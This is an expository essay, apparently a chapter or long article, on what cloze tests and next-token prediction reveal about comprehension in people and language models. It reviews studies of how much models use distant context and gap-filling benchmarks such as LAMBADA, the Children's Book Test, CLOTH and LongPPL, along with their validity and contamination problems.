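Pupils who could answer nine out of ten questions about a text failed to restore nearly half of its missing words, even though a cloze test shows the text on both sides of each gap. Pupils who restored fewer than 35 per cent learned little or nothing from reading. The exact figures depend on how hard the questions were, and easier questions would make the contrast greater. But any reader knows from experience that a sentence can be completely clear once read, even if nobody could have predicted how it would end.

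People can therefore understand a text without predicting it well, and small models predicted text better than people did while still writing less coherently. If next-token accuracy measured understanding on the same scale for people and models, GPT-Neo-125M would have understood the web pages better than any of the sixty players. Sutskever's argument that better prediction requires understanding beyond some point could still be right, but human accuracy can't be used to mark that point, because models surpassed human accuracy while they were still quite limited.

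Bormuth's figures also show that pupils who restored more words understood more. Something similar may hold among models, though a given cloze score may correspond to a different level of comprehension. Bormuth could convert cloze scores into comprehension scores because there were results from both kinds of test. A model that restores 55 per cent of the words in a passage might answer nearly all the questions about it or hardly any, so it has to be tested on the questions too. Those results may not hold after further training, because reinforcement learning can improve what a model does with a text while leaving its prediction loss almost the same.

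## How much of a model's prediction depends on distant text

A model that predicts "vase" correctly may have used the sentence about Ana, or only the words just before the gap. Researchers can find out by hiding or reordering the earlier text, as cloze researchers did with students, and measuring how much the prediction loss rises. This is much easier with a model, because it can process the same passage in ten arrangements without remembering the answers. It also gives a probability for every token, so researchers can measure even tiny effects.

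### The first experiments

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) were among the first to measure how much a model's predictions depend on distant text, in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They used an LSTM, a type of network that transformers have since largely replaced, and found that it gained almost nothing from text more than about 200 tokens back. Word order made no difference beyond the last few sentences, although which words appeared there still mattered. The researchers concluded that the model retained only rough information about the topic of distant text.

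A transformer can look directly at any earlier token that fits in its input, so it might do better. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained small transformers on Wikipedia. Some had an extra 512 tokens of earlier text, some had the same text altered in a particular way, and some had to do without it. If L is the prediction loss in each case, the share of the benefit that an alteration destroys is

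(L_altered − L_intact) / (L_missing − L_intact)

Shuffling the sentences removed only 14 per cent of the text's benefit to prediction when the altered text was at least 256 tokens away. A new model was trained for each alteration, since a model that has never seen shuffled text may predict badly just because its input looks strange. Similarly, the numbered list in Chihara's experiment may itself have made people predict worse.

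*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested two transformers that could take in about 8,000 tokens of a book. Their overall perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context. More distant text still improved predictions for a small set of tokens, such as names that had last appeared thousands of tokens earlier, but these were too few to affect the average.

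### How little context is enough

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, turned the question around and asked how little text a model needs. Their measure is the minimal context length. For a text s whose next token is t, it is

MCL(s | t) = the smallest ℓ for which Top₁(s₋ℓ) = t and p₁ − p₂ ≥ 0.2

where s₋ℓ is the last ℓ tokens of the text, Top₁ is the token to which the model gives the highest probability after seeing only those, and p₁ and p₂ are its two highest probabilities. So the model has to put the right token first, and by a clear margin.

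Suppose that a model is given only "asked who had broken the" from the vase passage. It assigns "window" a probability of 0.2 and "vase" 0.05, so it needs more context to predict "vase". If the context is extended backward a few words at a time, it eventually includes the word "vase" in the first sentence, 13 words back, and the model's probability for "vase" rises to 0.9. The minimal context length is then about 13.

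The researchers applied this to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using news, stories, Wikipedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. Between 75 and 80 per cent of the tokens they counted needed no more than the last 96 tokens of context, even when the full text was 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long. The pattern was similar in code, several other languages and Llama models of different sizes.

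Ninety-six tokens span several sentences, so this result doesn't show that prediction is "essentially sentence-bound", as Alderson claimed of cloze. Sentences in the two collections that Khandelwal's team used averaged 21 and 24 tokens, so 96 tokens hold about four of them, or perhaps three with newer tokenizers, which cut more words into pieces. In the main experiment, the researchers never tried fewer than 32 tokens, which is enough to reach from the middle of an average sentence back through most of the one before. "Vase" would therefore fall into the shortest category together with "up", although the cloze debate was about telling those two apart. The steps were also coarse. For the long documents, the researchers tried 32 tokens, then 96, then 160, so a token that needed 40 counts as one that needed 96.

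To compare the result with the cloze research, researchers would have to hide all text before the current sentence from the model, as Kibby did with readers. A cutoff at a fixed number of tokens groups tokens that depend only on their own sentence with tokens that also depend on the two or three sentences before it.

The researchers also counted only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text in view. This makes sense for their purpose, since one can't measure how much text a model needs for a prediction it never gets right, but it biases the sample. If the model fails to predict the culprit's name on the last page of a detective novel, that name isn't counted, however much of the book it depends on. The count also leaves out tokens where several words would fit equally well, because the model can't be confident in any one of them.

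The filter probably removes many tokens. GPT-3 ranked the right token first 56 per cent of the time on web pages, and the confidence rule removes some of the correct predictions too. If half of all tokens survive, then about 40 per cent of all tokens need no more than 96 tokens of context, about 10 per cent need more, and nobody knows about the remaining half. The share that needs more could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent. Trace's experiment on people had the same difficulty, because 62 per cent of the gaps either required outside knowledge or had no single answer.

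The count also depends on how good the model is. A better model gets some of the harder tokens right, which adds them to the count, and these presumably need distant text more often. So the figure of 75 to 80 per cent describes these three models on these texts, and it could be lower for the much stronger models of 2026.

Vakilian and colleagues use a second measure that partly avoids this problem. It finds the shortest stretch of text that gives the model nearly the same probabilities for all the likely tokens as the full text does. If the model splits its probability between "vase" and "ornament", the first measure may discard the token, but the second measures how much of the preceding text is needed to produce nearly the same split. On this measure, short contexts still dominated, but less strongly. Under the strictest definition of "nearly the same", some predictions needed only a short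 context, while a sizeable group needed almost the entire text, mostly in the shorter documents.

I think the safest reading is that a few sentences of nearby text are enough for most of a model's high-confidence predictions.

### Shuffled sentences and shuffled words

In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how the influence of earlier text fades with distance. The study used 449 documents in seven languages, including novels, news, talks and recorded conversation. Barenholtz marked a 30-token target in the middle of each document, then gave the model Llama-3.1-8B the text before it, doubling the amount each time up to 1,024 tokens. The model received each stretch once in its original order and once with all its tokens shuffled.

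The quantity of interest is how much more the model gains from ordered text than from the same tokens in disorder:

P(d) = (fall in perplexity with ordered text − fall with shuffled text) / number of tokens added

where d is the distance of the added text from the target. With invented figures, suppose that 64 more tokens lower the perplexity from 12.0 to 11.0 if they are in order, and from 14.0 to 13.8 if they are not. The ordered text gains an extra 0.8, which is 0.0125 for each added token.

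In all ten collections, P(d) fell roughly as 1/d. A token 100 places back contributes about a tenth as much as one 10 places back. But there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 places back as between 10 and 100, so the two stretches contribute about equally in total. Distant text can therefore contribute much more than one might expect from the minimal context lengths.

How much distant text contributes relative to nearby text depends on the unit of measurement. The average exponent was 1.04 in perplexity, which is very close to the 1/d decay at which every tenfold stretch of distance contributes equally. It was 1.18 in nats, the unit of prediction loss, so each tenfold stretch contributes about two-thirds as much as the nearer one before it (10^−0.18 ≈ 0.66).

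To separate the order of sentences from their content, Barenholtz compared four versions of the earlier text.

| Earlier text | What the model still has |
|---|---|
| Intact | Everything |
| Sentences shuffled | Every sentence, in random order |
| Sentences reversed | Every sentence beside its old neighbours, in backward order |
| Tokens shuffled | The same tokens, in no order |

The difference between intact text and shuffled sentences was mostly confined to the last 100 tokens or so. Further back, sentence order hardly mattered. The difference between shuffled sentences and shuffled tokens faded much more slowly and accounted for most of the effect of distant text. Distant text therefore helped the model more when its sentences were intact, whatever their order.

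This is a clear change from the LSTM of 2018, which made no use of word order that far back. Barenholtz did not train the model on shuffled tokens, so part of the effect could come from their unfamiliarity. But O'Connor and Andreas's results with retrained models suggest that most of the effect is real. Shuffling all the words in distant text removed 84 per cent of its benefit, while shuffling the sentences removed 14 per cent.

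Barenholtz also removed earlier sentences one at a time. About 90 per cent of the sentences within 32 tokens of the target had helped the model predict it. Beyond 500 tokens, 55 to 60 per cent had helped, which Barenholtz takes as a sign that influence is spread widely over the earlier text. But about half of the distant sentences would seem to help even if their effects were only random noise, so this is weak evidence about any particular sentence.

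### Models and people on scrambled passages

People show a similar pattern. Markham's students scored about 3 points lower when the sentences were scrambled, which could have been chance, while Kibby's readers lost 10 to 15 per cent when the other sentences were missing. For both readers and models, the content of the other sentences seems to matter more than their order. This supports the objection that scrambling is a poor test of whether readers use other sentences.

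The model results also help to explain why experiments on people so often found no effect from distant text. Bartoo's pupils gained nothing significant from 600 words of preceding text. In a comparable test of language models, O'Connor and Andreas report that going from 256 to 768 tokens of context lowered perplexity by roughly 4 per cent. The typical probability of the right token then rises by about 4 per cent, for example from 0.50 to 0.52. If pupils had gained as much, their scores would have risen by about 2 points. With the spread of scores that Markham found, an experiment would need more than 300 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting that gain. Pupils could therefore have used the earlier text as well as a model does without the experiments detecting it.

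In the LSTM, determiners such as "the" depended only on the last 10 tokens, while nouns and verbs benefited from text much further back. Nouns and verbs also most often became harder to predict in the experiment with ten-word fragments from 1959 when the fragments were out of order.

The comparison is limited because a cloze reader sees the text after the gap, which often makes the earlier text less necessary, while a next-word predictor sees only the text before it. Similar losses also don't mean that people and models use a sentence in the same way.

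Shanahan's students filled gaps just as well in scrambled passages as in intact ones, but wrote much worse summaries of the scrambled ones. O'Connor and Andreas warn that their own results might also look very different for summarising or answering questions. An experiment on word order within sentences suggests that this caution is justified. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined versions of RoBERTa, a masked-word model, that other researchers had trained on sentences with the words in random order. After further training on each task, a shuffled model scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the normal model on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. On a group of tasks that required closer attention to context, it scored 8.1 points lower.

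One of those tasks uses sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, which depends on word order. The figure of 8.1 may be somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have grouped the tasks after seeing which scores fell most. Even so, someone who looked only at GLUE would have thought that word order hardly mattered.

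The shuffling also left some order in place because the other researchers shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them. The pieces of a long word stayed together, and the model could learn from them that neighbouring tokens belong together. Markham's transplanted sentences had a similar flaw because they all came from the same passage.

### Ten thousand characters back

Shannon estimated how predictable English is to someone who knows the last 100 letters, and thought knowing more would not help much. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's figures fitted a different curve, on which uncertainty keeps falling in proportion to 1/√N as the number of known letters N grows.

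In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) tested how much distant text helps prediction by having four fairly small models play Shannon's game. Given 100 characters of context, the models' results were within Shannon's bounds. On ordinary web pages, their predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although more slowly than Hilberg's curve would suggest. Poetry was harder to predict, and the improvement did seem to level off.

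People gain little from distant text, at least when guessing the next letter. Burton and Licklider's players in 1955 did almost as well with the last 32 letters as with the last 10,000. But 10,000 letters is only about 2,100 tokens, so the result is compatible with the limit of about 2,000 tokens that Sun's team found in older models.

As the models were given more text, their average uncertainty fell. About half of the fall came from a growing share of tokens becoming almost certain, and the rest came from a slight improvement across the other tokens.

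Scheibner and colleagues also followed one model through its training. Its predictions from short contexts soon almost stopped improving, while those from long contexts kept improving slowly. This fits Wei's and Sutskever's argument that a model learns the easy local patterns first and has to get later gains from something harder. However, the effect was small, and a model could use distant text without understanding it.

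The models might use the earlier text only to identify the subject, such as football or tax law, and the kind of writer, which would make the next words easier to predict. Each extra paragraph would make both clearer. Scheibner and colleagues consider an explanation of this kind. O'Connor and Andreas tested something close to it by replacing the distant text with an earlier stretch of the same article, which should reveal the topic equally well. This removed 69 per cent of the benefit of the distant text, so the topic alone does not explain the whole benefit.

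But another of their tests is less encouraging. When they deleted everything except the nouns from the earlier text, the model still kept 80 per cent of the benefit for the 256 tokens that followed. The nouns in the vase passage, "Ana", "vase", "father" and "pieces", are enough to make "vase" a good guess for the last gap, but not to establish who dropped it.

### What an average can hide

If a share f of the tokens improves by g nats each and the rest stay the same, the average loss falls by

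ΔL = f × g

A gain of 1 nat on 2 per cent of tokens lowers the average loss by only 0.02 nats. Yet 1 nat is a large gain for a single token and can raise the probability of the right token from 0.30 to 0.82.

According to Cotra and Denain, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. That figure is also in nats per token, but OpenAI measured the loss on code, where tokens that depend on distant text may be more or less common than in prose. Very different changes in a model would produce the same fall in loss.

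| Share of tokens that improve | Gain on each | Example of the change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.022 nats | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| 1 in 45 | 1 nat | 0.30 to 0.82 |
| 1 in 180 | 4 nats | 0.016 to 0.90 |

Nobody would notice the change in the first row, but the change in the last row could be a large gain in comprehension. Using the first sentence of the vase passage improves the prediction of the last word by 2.9 nats. A gain of that size on one word in every 130 tokens would account for all of a year's progress.

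If no token became harder to predict, a fall of 0.022 nats in the average loss means that the loss fell by a full nat or more on at most 2.2 per cent of tokens. A nearly flat curve, like OpenAI's in those years, therefore rules out a large improvement on a large share of the text, but not a large improvement in comprehension.

The order of distant sentences affects average loss even less. In O'Connor and Andreas's models, the extra context reduced loss by about 0.04 nats, and shuffling its sentences removed 14 per cent of that benefit, or roughly 0.006 nats. A model could lose track of the order of events in a long story, and its loss would change by about a quarter of what METR reports for one year.

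A model's average loss can fall even if its comprehension gets worse. For example, a new model's loss might fall by 0.03 nats on 99 per cent of tokens, because it has learned more names and set phrases, but rise by 1 nat on the remaining 1 per cent, because it is worse at connecting sentences. Its average loss would still fall by about 0.02 nats.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's ordinary predictions understate what it has taken from a text. Vakilian and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave after seeing only the last 32 tokens with those it gave after seeing the full text. Where the two differed a lot, they raised the probabilities of the tokens that the full text had made more likely. With no further training, Mistral-7B's average score on questions about stories rose from 25.7 to 35.3 out of 100. The model had evidently picked up useful information from the story,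 but expectations based on the last few words partly kept that information from affecting its predictions. The researchers suspect that training causes this, because most of the tokens a model learns from can be predicted from nearby text alone.

One remedy, called key-token perplexity, is to average the loss over only those tokens that depend on distant text. This would reveal a gain like the one on "vase", but a low loss on those tokens would still not prove comprehension. One model that Sun and colleagues tested had learned to number chapters. When they changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the model's loss on the real "V" in the next heading, 2,300 tokens later, rose by more than 10 nats. Few tokens depend so heavily on such distant text, yet the model only needed to count to predict this one correctly.

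## Gap-filling benchmarks for language models and what they measured

Researchers tested language models on chosen gaps long before anyone averaged a loss over selected tokens. In 2011 Microsoft Research published 1,040 sentences, each with a missing word and five candidate answers, but single sentences cannot show whether a model combines information across sentences. Tests with longer passages followed in 2015, and they used cloze mainly because the questions were easy to produce. Existing reading tests for machines had only hundreds of documents, too few to train a neural network, whereas a program can remove words from a million texts and keep them as the answers. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such tests, rates cloze as the easiest kind to build and score, but a poor test of understanding because the answer is only a word or name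 from the text.

### A name missing from a news summary

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, two websites that summarise each article in a few bullet points. They removed one name at a time from the bullet points to make more than a million questions. In one, X replaces the name of a producer who will not press charges against the television host Jeremy Clarkson, and the model has to find that name in the article.

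The team noticed that a model could answer some questions without the article. For example, a reader familiar with the Daily Mail would complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate ___?" with "cancer". The team therefore replaced every name in both the article and the question with a code such as "ent193", and reshuffled the codes each time a model saw them, so that knowing about a person such as Jeremy Clarkson no longer helped. They concluded that scores on these questions "truly" measure reading comprehension.

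Readers do need the article, because the bullet point alone gives them little reason to prefer any of about 26 codes. The best of the first models answered 63.8 per cent of the CNN questions and 69.0 per cent of the Daily Mail ones. But a crude method that chose the code whose neighbouring words best matched the question got 50.9 and 55.5 per cent, so word matching alone achieved about four-fifths of the best scores.

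In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) read 100 randomly chosen CNN questions to see what answering each one required.

| What the question required | Questions |
|---|---|
| Finding the same words next to a name in the article | 13 |
| Recognising one sentence that paraphrases the question | 41 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 |
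| Combining several sentences | 2 |
| Nothing would help: the software had confused the names | 8 |
| Ambiguous or too hard, even for people | 17 |

Only two of the 75 sound questions required several sentences. In a sample of 100, such a low count could be chance, but the true share is unlikely to be above 7 per cent. The bullet point repeats something in the article, so a reader usually just has to find the sentence that says it. Readers can mostly fill these gaps when they have the wider text and can't when they don't, yet the gaps barely test cross-sentence comprehension. The with-and-without rule shows that readers needed other text, but not what they had to do with it.

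Chen and colleagues built a fairly simple network that scored 73.6 per cent on CNN. They thought this was close to the ceiling because a quarter of the questions were faulty or too hard. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016), which describes a rival system, says that its best results may be near the maximum for the same reason. The highest CNN score among the earlier systems listed in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) was 77.4 per cent, so within about a year and a half there was little room left for higher scores on the benchmark.

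### Children's books

Hill, Bordes and colleagues introduced the Children's Book Test in *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015). Each question uses 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book, with one word removed from the last sentence. The model chooses the missing word from ten words that appear in the passage. The benchmark has 669,343 training questions and 10,000 test questions, grouped by whether the missing word is a name, common noun, verb or preposition.

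One passage shows how well such a gap can test understanding. Mr Baxter warns Esther, a new teacher, that a Mr Cropper will make trouble for her. She then meets Cropper, finds him charming, and decides that Mr ___ had exaggerated. The missing name is Baxter, but a reader who repeats the latest name would answer Cropper.

The researchers also gave some of the questions to people, with and without the first 20 sentences. The last column gives the share of people's right answers that depended on the wider text, calculated as (p − q) / p, where p is the proportion of questions they answered correctly with those sentences and q is the proportion without them.

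| Missing word | People, last sentence only | People, whole passage | LSTM, whole passage | Share that needed the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 52.0% | 81.6% | 41.8% | 36% |
| Common noun | 64.4% | 81.6% | 56.0% | 21% |
| Verb | 71.6% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 14% |
| Preposition | 67.6% | 70.8% | 79.1% | 5% |

The LSTM, an older type of network that gained little from distant text, beat people on prepositions but fell far behind them on names. A single average over all four types of gap would have hidden this difference. The result revives the old argument about function words, now with each type of gap scored separately. Even so, people could often guess a name from its own sentence, so about two-thirds of their right answers on names, the best type of gap, don't show whether they used the other 20 sentences.

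Four years later OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 89.1 per cent on names and 93.3 per cent on common nouns, above the human scores. But the human scores are not the highest possible. In a sample that Hill's team examined, annotators could not guess roughly a fifth of the words even with the whole passage.

### LAMBADA

In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) kept only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. They took short passages from unpublished novels and removed the last word. They first discarded every passage in which any of four simple language models gave the missing word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Two people, one after the other, then had to guess the word correctly from the whole passage. Finally, up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three tries each. The passage was discarded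 if any of them guessed the word.

About one passage in 25 passed the filter, leaving 10,022 at a cost of $1.24 each. The filter is not perfect, because if one person in ten can guess a word from its sentence, there is still a 35 per cent chance that ten people will all fail to guess it.

The first reader guessed the missing word in roughly 15 per cent of passages, and the second reader also guessed it in 8.5 per cent, so the second got only about 57 per cent of the words that the first had guessed. A third reader would probably do better than 57 per cent on the words that both got right, but far from perfectly. For nearly half of those words, at least one person then guessed the word from the last sentence alone. The team had already removed words that simple models predicted easily, so the proportion in ordinary fiction may well be higher.

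In one LAMBADA passage, a woman tells a man with a cigarette to click the shutter, and the last sentence says that he took the ___. The answer, "camera", appears nowhere earlier in the passage. However, more than 80 per cent of the benchmark's missing words do appear earlier, compared with under 15 per cent before people filtered the passages. Nearly half of the missing words are names, and choosing a capitalised word from the passage at random gives the right answer 7.3 per cent of the time. A reader can therefore fill most of the gaps by repeating the right noun from the passage, without following the story.

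The first models tested on LAMBADA scored no higher than 0.1 per cent. The same models scored between 8.5 and 21.9 per cent on unfiltered passages from the same novels, so they were competent by the standards of the day. Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly due to the test's design, because they had removed passages whose missing word similar models could predict.

On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2 reached 63 per cent in 2019 and GPT-3 reached 76 per cent in 2020. GPT-3 rose to 86 per cent when OpenAI's researchers showed it a few examples written as fill-in-the-blank exercises, and Google's PaLM reached about 90 per cent in 2022. GPT-3's ten-point gain came from the change of format, not from a better grasp of the story, because the examples showed that the missing word had to end the sentence. GPT-2 had gained about as much, also without grasping the story any better,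 when its developers stopped it from answering with words like "the".

Scores near 90 per cent are probably above what a person new to the passages would get, so LAMBADA can no longer distinguish between strong models. Its results did show that training on next-word prediction, without special training on such gaps, was enough for models to fill most gaps that people cannot fill from one sentence.

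### Gaps that teachers chose

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2017) returned to rational deletion in CLOTH, the dataset they introduced in *Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers*. They collected English exams for middle and high schools from Chinese websites and kept 7,131 passages with 99,433 gaps. Teachers had chosen each gap to test grammar, vocabulary or reasoning, and had written three wrong options for it that usually fit the grammar.

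The best language model in the study was trained on a billion-word corpus. The researchers put each option into the gap and chose the one that made the whole stretch of text most probable, so that the model could use the text after the gap as well as before it.

| | One sentence | More text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.3% | 85.9% (whole passage) |
| Language model | 69.5% | 70.7% (three sentences) |

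With one sentence of context, the model scored nearly as well as people. People gained 14.6 points when given the whole passage, while the model gained 1.2 when given three sentences. Xie and colleagues concluded that the model could solve almost every short-range gap but lacked long-range reasoning. The claim about short-range gaps is too strong, since two equal averages can come from success on different gaps. The claim about long-range reasoning fairly describes this model, but it was trained on separate sentences, so its training didn't require it to learn how sentences connect. It was also given less text than people were.

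The human scores show how much the gaps themselves demand. By the same rule as before, 17 per cent of people's right answers depended on the rest of the passage. With four options, however, people who know nothing still get a quarter right. If k is the share of gaps that people can really fill, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

which gives k = 0.81 with the passage and 0.62 without it. On that basis, 24 per cent of the gaps that people could fill needed other sentences. The researchers had also paid people to label 3,000 gaps by the information they required, and the labels put 22.4 per cent in this category. The agreement is reassuring, because expert judgements about gaps have a poor record. It also means that three-quarters of the gaps in a test written by teachers were about grammar or could be filled from a single sentence.

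Xie and colleagues argue that teachers' gaps are harder than automatic ones. A small network trained and tested on automatic gaps got 81.5 per cent right, while one trained and tested on the teachers' gaps got 48.4 per cent. But the wrong options for the automatic gaps were random words, many of which would not fit the grammar, so the experiment doesn't show whether the teachers were better at choosing gaps or at writing wrong answers.

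### Taking away the passage, the question or the story

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on several popular tests with either the passage or the question missing. On bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with 20 kinds of questions, models that never saw the question got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 kinds. On the Children's Book Test, models did about as well with only the last sentence as with all 21. Scores fell more on the CNN questions, presumably because codes replaced the names in them.

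On the Children's Book Test, people filled in 82 per cent of the missing names with the passage and 52 per cent without it, so the passage contains useful information. If a model's score does not fall when the passage is removed, either the gaps can be filled without it or the model isn't using it. Only a comparison with readers who do use the passage can show which is true.

Story Cloze, from 2016, removes a whole sentence instead of a word. The reader sees the first four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. Roy Schwartz and colleagues (2017) trained a simple classifier on only the style of the endings, such as their length and the words in them, without using the story. It chose correctly 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The people who wrote the endings evidently wrote differently when asked for a wrong one.

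Checking the passage would not have revealed this flaw, because it was in the options. The surest protection is to keep both options and change the story so that the wrong ending becomes the right one. A classifier that looks only at the style of the endings will choose the same one for both versions of the story, so it must get one of them wrong.

### Facts and negation in BERT

Masked-word models also made it easy to test recall of facts. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues turned facts into gaps such as "Dante was born in ___" and checked whether BERT, Google's early masked-word model, supplied the right word. On the largest set of facts in their collection, called LAMA, the larger version of BERT ranked the right word first about a third of the time. Like a gap for the year the Titanic sank, these gaps come with no passage to understand, so LAMA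 measures only what a model remembers, as it was meant to.

Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT Is Not* (2020) tested BERT on sentences from psychology experiments on people. BERT completed both "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" with "bird". On the simplest set of such sentences, it ranked the true completion above the false one in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negated ones. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze (2020) found the same when they added negation to LAMA. They also put a misleading word before the sentence, and BERT completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk".

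This is good evidence that BERT used a shortcut. Its answer depended on which words go together, and "not" barely changed it. When given the misleading word, BERT copied it. But people's first reactions show something similar. In the 1983 experiment that supplied the robin sentences, electrical recordings of the brain showed less surprise at "A robin is not a bird" than at "A robin is not a tree", although the participants knew which was true. A single prediction may be more like that first reaction than like a considered judgement.

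Negated gaps are also hard to score, since thousands of words truthfully complete "A robin is not a ___". Ettinger avoided this problem by comparing one true completion with one false one. *Language Models Are Not Naysayers* (Thinh Hung Truong and colleagues, 2023) still found GPT-3 and its immediate successors insensitive to negation on several tests. All of these models came before those that reason at length, so the results are poor evidence about current systems.

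### Perplexity on key tokens

A benchmark whose gaps are chosen by hand covers only the texts its makers had time for. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated the choice, so that any long document can serve as a test. Their method, LongPPL, is rational deletion in which a model, rather than a human tester, chooses the gaps.

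A strong reference model reads the document twice. For each token t, it gives one probability with all the preceding text in view and another with only the last K tokens, where K is 4,096 in the main experiment. The gain is

gain(t) = ln P(t | all preceding text) − ln P(t | last K tokens)

A token counts as key if

gain(t) > 2 and ln P(t | all preceding text) > −2

The first condition means that the distant text made the right token at least 7.4 times as likely. The second means that the token's probability ended up above 0.135, which excludes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full context. If the sentence about Ana were the only useful clue and lay more than 4,096 tokens back, "vase" would qualify, since its probability rises eighteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.9. It would not qualify in the original passage, because the clue is only 13 words away. The researchers then compute the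 tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

The researchers checked their selection of tokens on LongEval, a benchmark in which a model has to find a number in one of many lines of text. Most of the expected reply repeats the question, so they knew which tokens should count. Together, the two conditions classified 98.2 per cent of tokens correctly. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens had a gain above 2.

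The table shows how each measure, taken on 50 of those reports, correlates with models' scores on three long-text benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a useful measure should have a correlation close to −1.

| | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

An average over all tokens can miss an ability that only a small share of them reveals. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggested that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles nearby text.

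However, the correlations are with success on long inputs, which does not always require comprehension. Finding a number in a list, for example, takes memory and accurate lookup. The models also differed widely in how well they handled long texts, and Brown's experience with one cloze test suggests that the correlations would be weaker among models of similar ability.

LongPPL has the same bias as the count of minimal context lengths. It leaves out any token that the reference model cannot predict, so predicting that token doesn't improve a better model's score. Letting each model choose its own key tokens doesn't solve the problem, because Fang and colleagues found that the measure then stopped distinguishing good models from bad. A fairly small reference model worked about as well as a large one, which suggests that most key tokens in government reports are not very hard to predict.

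*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context made more than 40 per cent of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting. That count includes even the tiniest improvement, while a key token must become several times more likely, so the result does not necessarily contradict the figure of under 10 per cent. A smaller share of tokens became harder to predict, so some of the changes in both directions are probably noise.

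Key tokens appear to matter for learning too. Fang and colleagues continued training a model on long books, giving more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with distant text. After 100 steps, it scored 46 per cent on LongEval, compared with 24 per cent for a model trained in the usual way. When the training text was a collection of scientific papers, the same change made no difference to the LongEval score after 100 steps, though it helped a little on the other two benchmarks. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) also suspect that weighting all tokens equally holds models back.

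LongPPL is a poor choice for short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested it on models' written-out reasoning, where ordinary perplexity had a correlation of 0.82 and two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62. The LongPPL estimate also occasionally becomes enormous when there are few key tokens to average, so *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips any document with fewer than ten.

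### Validity and recalled answers

The flaws in these benchmarks are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent gave any evidence of construct validity, 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and about a third compared models with people. Exact matching was part of the scoring in 81.3 per cent and the only method in 40.7 per cent, so the exact-word rule that frustrated language learners is now usually applied to language models. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate, but the flaws would still be common even if the figures were off by a fair amount.

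Models may also have seen the answer in training, an advantage few human readers have. Researchers call this contamination. For LAMBADA, Paperno's team chose unpublished novels so that general knowledge would not help, but their source, the Book Corpus, became standard training material for language models, including BERT. The Children's Book Test uses old books that are free online. When OpenAI tested GPT-2 on it, they found *The Jungle Book* in both the test and the training text, so they reported results on a different part of the benchmark.

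Contamination sometimes inflates a score only slightly. OpenAI's researchers estimated that GPT-2's accuracy on LAMBADA would fall from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent without the passages that overlapped with its training text. For GPT-3 the difference was within half a point. In other cases contamination matters more. Bean and colleagues point out that models scored significantly lower on new problems of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

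Hiding the context does not reliably reveal whether a model has memorised the answer. Suppose it has memorised the vase passage. The fragment "asked who had broken the ___" may not trigger recall, since many stories contain similar words, but the whole passage does. The model then fails without the first sentence and succeeds with it, as a reader who understood the passage would. Changing the passage distinguishes recall from understanding. If Ana drops the jug instead and the model still answers "vase", it is reciting the original.

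### A procedure for a new test

A researcher who wants to know whether a model combines information across sentences can put these lessons together as follows.

1. **Choose the gaps.** Write down what each gap should require, such as a word from another sentence, the order of events or an inference about the whole situation. Include some gaps that need only their own sentence and some that need outside knowledge, for comparison. Aim for at least 50 gaps of each type, spread over many passages, because gaps in the same passage tend to succeed or fail together. Put each gap at the end of a sentence, and end the passage there, so that people and next-word predictors see the same text.
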